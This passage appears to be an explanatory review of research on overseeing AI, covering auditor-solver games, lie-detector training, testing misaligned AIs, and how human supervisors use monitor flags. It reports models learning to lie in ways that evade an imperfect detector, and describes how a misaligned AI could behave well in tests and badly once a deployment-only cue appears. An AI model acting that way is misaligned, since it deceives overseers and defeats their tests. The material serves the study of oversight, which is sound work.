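Wrong verdicts can also encourage auditing, because the auditor is rewarded whenever the review condemns an answer, even wrongly. With Monitor 1's accuracy, reviews condemn 40% of aligned answers, so the auditor gains from auditing even if the solver never misbehaves. The solver is then always aligned and the auditor always audits. Agarwal and colleagues consider this outcome undesirable because audits may be expensive. The aligned solver is also penalised 40% of the time. With Monitor 2's accuracy, both sides still randomise, and 21% of answers are misaligned, slightly fewer than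 the 25% with perfect reviews.

They also propose a way to keep an auditor from hiding errors by never flagging anything. A judge, either a person or a more expensive automated procedure, reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the unflagged ones. The penalty depends on the judge's verdict, and both the auditor and the solver can be penalised for an unflagged error that the random review finds.

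Suppose the auditor is as accurate as Monitor 2, the judge rejects 90% of false answers and 5% of true ones, and the judge sees every flagged answer and one in ten unflagged answers. A false answer is then penalised 74% of the time and a true one 1% of the time. If flags alone triggered the penalty, those rates would be 80% and 10%. The gap between the two rates, which determines deterrence, is about the same with or without the judge, but the judge makes penalties for an honest solver much rarer. The calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate on flagged and unflagged answers, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that it may not be.

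Random review also helps the supervisor estimate how much the auditor misses. If she counts each randomly reviewed answer ten times, her estimate is right on average, as measured by the judge's verdicts, but it will be noisy if she reviews only a few answers.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

Training can't be relied on to reach the equilibrium in which both sides randomise, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards as training proceeds. Their experiment uses two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, a small open coding model, one as the solver and the other as the auditor. The solver either abstains or submits code for a programming problem, which amounts to claiming that the code works. The auditor either writes a test that it predicts the code will fail or accepts the code. Separate tests determine whether the code is correct.

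In each of 80 rounds, a controller picks one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that have recently led to good outcomes. It scores outcomes as 1 for correct code that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for an error the auditor catches, 0.1 for abstaining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an error the auditor misses.

With the adaptive method, the share of attempts on held-out problems that ended in wrong code fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, counting abstentions as attempts. Agarwal and colleagues compared this with a fixed reward for correctness, a fixed version of the more detailed rewards, and training the solver alone. All three ended near 60%, and the adaptive method produced 52% less wrong code than the best of them, which reached 59.8%. On LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark, the solver submitted wrong code for 56.8% of problems with the adaptive method and 84.0% with the fixed reward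 for correctness, a 32% reduction.

On LiveCodeBench, the improvement seems to come from abstaining rather than better programming. When the researchers forced the trained solver to attempt every problem, it failed 85% of them, which is also how often the original model submitted wrong code. The trained solver failed 99% of the problems it would otherwise have declined, so it had at least learned when to abstain. But it solved fewer problems overall than the solver trained with the fixed reward for correctness, and it abstained so often that it scored lower than even the original model on the researchers' own scale.

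A supervisor may still prefer a solver that abstains to one that submits bad code. But when the researchers trained a solver by itself and rewarded it for abstaining, it ended up abstaining almost every time, so it wasn't useful.

With the detailed rewards held fixed, the auditor almost stopped writing tests, declining 99.7% of the time in a check midway through training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the inspection game, saying that auditing stopped being worthwhile as correct solutions became common. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of the solver's attempts on held-out problems were still wrong at the end. Perhaps the auditor's tests exposed errors too rarely for auditing to be worthwhile, however often the solver was wrong.

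The main results come from one training run per method, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The researchers gave each method the same number of training updates, but the methods with an auditor used more total computation. Verdicts are also unusually clean in programming, because tests can check the code.

### Training with an imperfect lie detector

A developer often can't check every answer reliably. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* studies what happens when an imperfect lie detector helps decide which answers training rewards. The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question and two answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. They trained a probe as the detector, using correct labels for 5% of the examples, and then used it to help label the rest.

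They assumed that a cheap reviewer prefers a convincing lie to the truth, and that a more careful reviewer checks whatever the probe flags. An undetected lie therefore earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Compared with telling the truth, a lie gains 1 if the probe misses it and loses 2 if the probe catches it. A false alarm doesn't lower the reward for a truthful answer, since the careful reviewer recognises the answer as true. By the deterrence condition, honesty should earn at least as much as lying, on average, once *q* reaches 1/3.

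The results depended heavily on the training method. In one method, GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and training reinforces those that score best. Models trained this way lied more than 85% of the time when the detection rate was below about 0.7. In one comparison, 93% of answers were lies after training with a detection rate of 0.57, and 8% after training with a rate of 0.95.

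Models trained with DPO, which learns from existing pairs of answers, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. They lied 15% of the time at a detection rate of 0.82, and gradually more often as detection weakened.

The deterrence condition fails here because it treats *q* as fixed. The researchers measured the detection rate on the answers in the dataset, but deterrence depends on the detection rate for the lies the model could learn to tell. Training with a weaker detector could produce a model whose lies the detector mostly missed. An operator should therefore measure *q* again on the trained model's own reports, using a check that was not used in training.

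Keeping the model close to an honest starting point also helped. With a detection rate of about 0.7, a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model brought the share of lies towards zero. The paper recommends a detection rate above 0.9, training on existing answers, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest model, and a separate monitor to check the result. On its own data, the probe reached a detection rate of 0.91 with a false-alarm rate of 0.01.

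It is unclear how well these findings apply to the largest models. The main experiments used a single dataset, simulated reviewers and an 8-billion-parameter model that its developer had already trained to be honest. Detectors of this kind tend to become more accurate as models grow. But the researchers expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn which lies succeed, and they note that developers of reasoning models now tie training less closely to the starting model.

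### Why better signals make incentives cheaper

An AI trained to maximise its average reward is indifferent to risk, but agency theory, the branch of economics about hiring someone whose effort the employer can't see, mostly deals with people who dislike risk. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, derived the condition under which adding an imperfect signal improves a contract that depends only on the outcome. This led to the *informativeness principle*. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) states that under this principle, a contract should include every signal that is informative about effort.

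Suppose an employer wants a worker to be careful, which costs him 1 unit of utility. His utility from pay is its square root, and he will take the job only if he expects at least 1 unit after that cost. A monitor flags careless work with probability *q* and careful work with probability *f*. For care to be worthwhile, an unflagged job must give him at least 1/(*q* − *f*) more utility than a flagged one. His pay must also provide an average utility of 2. The cheapest contract that does both has an expected cost of

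4 + f(1 − f)/(q − f)²

If the employer could see his effort, she would pay him 4. Anything she pays above that compensates him for the risk of an undeserved flag. This extra pay is 0.79 with Monitor 1 and 0.18 with Monitor 2, although the two monitors were equally accurate with agent A. Halving Monitor 2's false-alarm rate would reduce the extra pay from 0.18 to 0.08, while halving its miss rate would reduce it only to 0.14.

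Son Ku Kim's general criterion, published in 1995, is that one monitor makes incentives cheaper than another when its likelihood ratio for careless versus careful work is more widely spread around the same average. In the example, the worker's compensation for risk equals one divided by the variance of that ratio when he is careful.

*The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Edmans, 2014) points out that the informativeness principle shows only that precision has a benefit. An employer deciding whether to pay for precision must also know how large the benefit is. In this example, replacing Monitor 1 with Monitor 2 saves her 0.61 per job.

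Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring the actions of an agent who is indifferent to risk, because the employer can tie the agent's pay to the outcome instead. Holmstrom therefore assumes a risk-averse agent. An AI that maximises expected reward is indifferent to risk, but monitors can still be useful for it, because a supervisor who seldom learns whether a change was safe can't base the reward on that outcome.

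For such an AI, the drawback of an imprecise monitor is instead that training needs more examples. If true and false reports are equally common, it takes almost twice as many reports with Monitor 1 as with Monitor 2 to estimate the difference between the flag rates of true and false reports with the same percentage error.

### When a principal does better knowing less

Jacques Crémer argued in 1995 that more information can hurt an employer who can't commit in advance to how she will respond. Suppose half of all workers are able, nobody knows which, and only an able worker who makes an effort succeeds. An employer who sees only the result and expects everyone to try will replace anyone who fails, because she will conclude that he isn't able. This gives every worker who values the job a reason to try. If she could also see ability directly, she would keep an able worker even after he failed,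 so he would have no reason to try.

The penalty *L* in the deterrence condition has the same weakness. A threat to withdraw an AI agent after a flag is less credible if a closer look would usually show that the agent was still the best one available.

In 2005, Andrea Prat distinguished information about an expert's actions from information about their consequences. An expert who wants to seem able may do what people expect of an able expert, even when his own evidence favours a different choice. Observing his actions can therefore make his decisions worse, while observing the results helps. By the same reasoning, a monitor that judges how careful a coding agent's work looks could be less useful than one that runs the code.

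Information about results can also reduce effort. Rodina shows that revealing a worker's full output does not always maximise his effort, even if effort raises output and high output is a sign of ability. Full disclosure does maximise effort if output also reveals more about ability when the worker tries harder.

### Testing an AI that cannot be punished

An operator may be able to penalise an AI only by not deploying it. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study what tests can achieve in that case. In their model, a principal decides whether to deploy an AI that is either aligned or misaligned. If she deploys it, she gets *G* from a good action and −1 from a bad one, while a misaligned AI gets −1 from the good action and *R* from the bad one. If she doesn't deploy it, both get 0.

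If the misaligned AI knows when it is in a test, it behaves well there and badly afterwards, so the test is worthless. Chen and colleagues suppose instead that the AI can't tell a test from the real task and doesn't remember earlier tests. It must then behave well with the same probability *p* every time. If the principal deploys only after *N* good results, the misaligned AI chooses *p* to maximise

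pᴺ((1 − p)R − p)

The misaligned AI's best choice is to behave well with probability *p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1). With *R* = 1 and one test, it behaves well, and so passes, a quarter of the time. With five tests, it behaves well 42% of the time but passes all five only 1.3% of the time. With enough tests, the principal can screen out nearly every misaligned AI.

The principal can sometimes do better by deploying a misaligned AI than by rejecting it. Suppose *G* and *R* are both 3. The misaligned AI still benefits from deployment if it behaves well up to 75% of the time, and the principal benefits if it behaves well more than 25% of the time. She can run many tests and commit to deploying any AI that behaves well in at least a set share of them, slightly below 75%. A misaligned AI will then behave well about 75% of the time, both in tests and in deployment, which is worth 2 to her.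 If half of all AIs are misaligned, she gets about 2.5 on average, compared with 1.5 if she deploys only the aligned ones.

This extra gain requires commitment. If deploying the misaligned AI were clearly worthwhile, the principal would deploy it whatever the tests showed, so the AI would have no reason to behave well. Without commitment she can get no more than 1.5, the payoff from perfect screening.

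The principal could also choose the number of tests at random while letting the AI remember everything. If every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely, a misaligned AI with *R* = 1 does best by behaving badly at once, and she catches it 99% of the time. But she must be willing to deploy an untested AI one time in a hundred. Chen and colleagues prove that, without commitment, tests that the AI remembers never leave her better off than deciding from her prior alone.

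An AI may pick up clues about whether it is in a test. Screening still works with enough tests if every clue the AI might see in deployment also appears in tests with some minimum probability. If some detail appears only in deployment, a misaligned AI can behave well until it sees that detail, and no number of tests will expose the misalignment.

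## How people use what a monitor tells them

A better monitor never makes a supervisor's decisions worse on average if she updates by Bayes' rule and the AI's behaviour is fixed. But real supervisors may give the monitor's results too little weight, or read the AI's reports less carefully because they expect the monitor to catch the errors. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people used an AI's prediction to help them judge whether statements were true.

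### Fact-checking with an AI's prediction

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran an online experiment with statements drawn from Wikipedia, about 65% of them true. For each statement, participants saw a probability that it was true, based on the output of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 70% of the statements given a probability of 0.7 were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

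In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%). But they did better than the AI when its confidence was low and worse when its confidence was high. At a score of 0.5, where following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, they were right 62% of the time. At scores below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by following it. A Bayesian would never do worse than the AI at any score, because she could always follow it.

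Participants also worked less when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it scored 0.5.

Participants seem to have underused the AI's predictions mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. They made these estimates by assuming that everyone combines the evidence by the same rule, and they hadn't planned the analysis in advance. In an earlier study, by contrast, radiologists gave the AI too little weight but weren't overconfident.

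Either error could lead a supervisor to ignore a correct flag. Suppose half of agent A's changes are safe, and a supervisor's own reading of the code justifies odds of 3 to 1 that a change is safe. Monitor 2 (*q* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1) then flags it. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the flag should divide her odds by 8. The probability that the change is safe is then 0.27, so she should reject it. In log odds, the participants gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6, when both should be 1. With those weights, she would put the probability at 0.52. With the radiologists' weights, 0.26 for the AI's prediction and 0.87 for their own evidence, she would put it at 0.60. She would approve the change in both cases.

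### Letting the AI decide some cases

The researchers used the first stage to work out who should decide which statements. They measured how often people were right at each score and compared this with the accuracy of simply following the AI. The best policy lets the AI decide when its score is below 0.33 or above 0.69. People decide the rest, about 45% of the statements, and see the score. In the second stage, 2,000 people judged eight statements under each of five policies:

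| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No prediction | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | The AI's score | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three possible scores | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | No prediction | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | The AI's score | 74.9% |

The best policy was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than showing people every score and letting them decide, and 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. Nearly all the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the scores for their share added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

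In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what would happen with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, if people responded to its scores as the 2024 participants had. With web search, the model judges 86.4% of the statements correctly. If people saw its scores and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements to judge, but would be only about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the model alone.

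A monitor's score is the same kind of evidence as these predictions, so supervisors would probably underuse its most confident results too, but the experiment doesn't test that. Its participants were amateurs judging politically neutral statements, and they learned the right answer after each one. A supervisor may have more expertise but less feedback, especially about changes she rejects. Letting a monitor approve reports by itself is also riskier, because an AI that adapts could learn which false reports get a confident clean result.

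### Acting on a lie detector

Acting on a flag can also mean accusing someone of lying, and von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues found in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024) that people are reluctant to do so. They collected true and false statements about people's weekend plans and trained an algorithm to tell them apart. It flagged 81% of false statements and 47% of true ones. Then 2,040 judges each read one statement, knowing that half of the statements were false. A judge earned £0.50 for a correct verdict, and the writer could lose a bonus if the judge called the statement a lie.

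Judges who worked alone called only 19% of the statements lies and were right 46% of the time, no better than chance. In another group, judges could buy the algorithm's prediction for £0.05, and 31% of them did. Of these buyers, 85% made an accusation when the prediction was "lie" and 6% did when it was "truth". The buyers don't seem to have been more inclined to accuse to begin with. In a third group, 32% of judges asked for the prediction but never received it, and their accusation rate didn't differ significantly from that of the judges who didn't ask.

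In the last group, every judge saw the prediction without asking. These judges accused 40% of the time after "lie" and 13% of the time after "truth". Von Schenk and colleagues infer that the people who wouldn't have asked for the prediction ignored it completely. The numbers fit this well, since the rates would have been 40% and 15% if 31% of the judges had behaved like the buyers and the rest like those who chose not to buy.

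A judge who always followed the algorithm would have been right 67% of the time. Judges who saw its prediction were right 56% of the time, gaining about half of the possible improvement over judging alone. They knew the algorithm was better than people on average, but had to guess how reliable each prediction was.

Supervisors may be less reluctant to reject an AI's report than a person's, since no one loses a bonus. But they may still hesitate if a rejection delays a colleague's release.

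### Failing to notice and failing to object

A supervisor may accept a false report because she can't tell it from a true one, or because she wants more evidence before she objects. Signal detection theory separates these two problems. *Sensitivity* is the ability to tell true reports from false ones, and *response bias* is the tendency to object more or less readily. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people overseeing AI.

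In the standard version, each report gives the supervisor some amount of evidence that it is false. The amount is normally distributed, with a higher average for false reports and the same spread for both kinds. She objects when the evidence exceeds a cut-off. Let *z* convert a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations from the mean, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then

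sensitivity = z(q) − z(f)

bias = −(z(q) + z(f))/2

A sensitivity of zero means that she can't tell true from false, and a positive bias means that she is reluctant to object. The results of the lie-detection experiment imply these figures:

| | *q* | *f* | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 0.16 | 0.23 | −0.26 | 0.88 |
| Judges who could buy the prediction | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
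| Judges who all saw the prediction | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.94 | −0.40 |

Showing everyone the prediction more than doubled the share of lies that the judges caught, with almost no increase in false accusations. Offering it for sale led to about as many accusations, but nearly half of them were wrong. Each of these rates has a margin of error of up to six percentage points, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

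Even when all the judges saw the prediction, they were too reluctant to accuse, assuming they cared only about their own bonus. Half of the statements were false and both kinds of mistake reduced the bonus equally, so the best approach was to favor neither accusing nor trusting. Some reluctance is usually right when false reports are rare.

A detection rate alone can't separate sensitivity from bias. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped a dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, but this doesn't show whether they missed the danger or noticed it and approved the command anyway. Training might help if they missed the danger, but if they noticed it, making it easier or less disruptive to stop a command might help more.

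Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection, and they say it succeeds only if the overseer has access to the relevant evidence, notices it, and interprets it correctly. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI's score was on the screen, so the main problem was probably interpretation.

Gaube and colleagues add two conditions for intervening. The overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and some useful action must be feasible. For example, a programmer who can't block a change gets no value from even a perfect flag. The researchers tried a template based on their framework on four cases, including hiring and air traffic control. The template helped reveal unclear responsibilities, but they didn't measure whether it led overseers to catch more errors.

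### When the supervisor stops looking

Gaube and colleagues also warn that people are bad at staying alert during long periods of passive monitoring. A monitor could make this worse by giving the supervisor a reason to pay less attention.

Suppose a supervisor catches 60% of false reports on her own, and a monitor catches 75%. If she keeps reading as carefully as before and their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.25 = 10% of false reports, so together they catch 90%. If she stops reading and relies on the monitor's flags, she catches only 75%, a gain of 15 percentage points instead of 30. If she relies on a monitor that catches less than 60%, more false reports get through than when she had no monitor.

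She may read less carefully without stopping altogether. If her own detection rate falls to *e*, the two together catch

1 − (1 − e)(1 − q)

If the monitor catches half of the false reports, they do at least as well as she did alone when *e* is at least 0.2. If it catches a quarter, *e* must be at least 0.47.

Reading less can be reasonable. Suppose that catching a false report is worth 1 to the supervisor, and that the effort of reading is equivalent to losing 0.4 for every false report that arrives. On her own, she catches 60% of false reports and gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per false report. With a monitor that catches half of them, reading would catch only another 30%, and a gain of 0.3 doesn't justify the effort, so she stops. She now gains 0.5 instead of 0.2, but the share of false reports caught falls from 60% to 50%, so an employer who cares about the errors but not about her time would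 be worse off.

In the fact-checking experiment, seeing the AI's score reduced people's effort only slightly. When people made every decision, those who saw the score spent about 8% less time per statement and clicked the search link 11% less often than those who didn't. The researchers estimated that this hardly changed how often a participant's own evidence pointed to the right answer. The largest drop was 2.7 percentage points, on statements that the AI scored below 0.25.

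The effect can be much larger. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 field experiment with recruiters by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which more precise AI predictions reduced effort by nearly 40%, and overall accuracy was higher with a less precise AI. The fact-checking sessions were also short, with a median of 44 minutes in the first stage, so they are weak evidence of how a supervisor would behave after months of almost entirely true reports.

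### Who has a reason to check

How carefully someone checks an AI also depends on who is liable for its mistakes. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares holding an AI system's operator liable for harm with holding its developer liable.

In the model, the operator chooses between a safe option worth nothing and a risky one worth *V* to him. The risky option has probability *b* of causing harm *H* to other people and a reputational loss *d* to the operator. The AI recommends one of the options. It is reliable with probability *a*, in which case its recommendation is right. Otherwise it hallucinates and is right half the time. The operator can check a recommendation, which lowers his payoff by *k* and exposes a hallucination with probability *q*.

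Let *L* = *b*(*H* + *d*) − *V*, his expected loss from taking the risky option without any advice if he is liable for the harm. When *L* is positive and checking is cheap enough, a liable operator checks a recommendation to take the risk if

((1 − q)L + k) / ((1 − q)L + k + 2(1 − b)(V − k)) ≤ a ≤ (qL − k) / (qL − k + 2(1 − b)k)

In one of De Chiara and colleagues' numerical examples, *V* = 4, *H* = 20, *d* = 4, *b* = 0.3, *q* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.2. The operator checks when *a* is between 0.14 and 0.89, where the AI is right between 57% and 95% of the time. If the AI is less accurate than that, he takes the safe option whatever it recommends, and if it is more accurate, he follows its recommendation without checking.

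At *a* = 0.5, if the operator is liable, checking a recommendation to take the risk raises his expected payoff from 1.00 to 1.87. If the developer is liable instead, the operator expects 3.50 without checking, and a check could only reduce this, so in this example he never checks, however inaccurate the AI is. He would consider checking only if his reputational loss from a bad outcome exceeded 13.3.

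Developer liability, by contrast, gives the developer a reason to invest in accuracy. Buyers can't see how much a developer has invested, so a developer who doesn't pay for harm has no such reason. De Chiara and colleagues therefore find that operator liability can be better overall only when it leads the operator to check. With the investment costs in their example, operator liability is better when the AI's reliability before any investment is between 0.14 and about 0.65. Above that range, developer liability is better. A liable operator would still check at reliabilities up to 0.89, but the developer's investment is worth more than those checks.

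A third rule makes the developer liable only if the operator has checked. This gives the operator the strongest reason to check, but he may do so just to avoid liability. In the example, if courts can see the result of the check, he would be willing to check and then take the risk even when the AI recommending it was no better than a coin toss. The rule also requires him to prove in court that he checked.

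When the developer is liable, a more accurate AI can also reduce the combined profits of developer and operator, because the operator may stop checking even though checking is still worth more than it costs.
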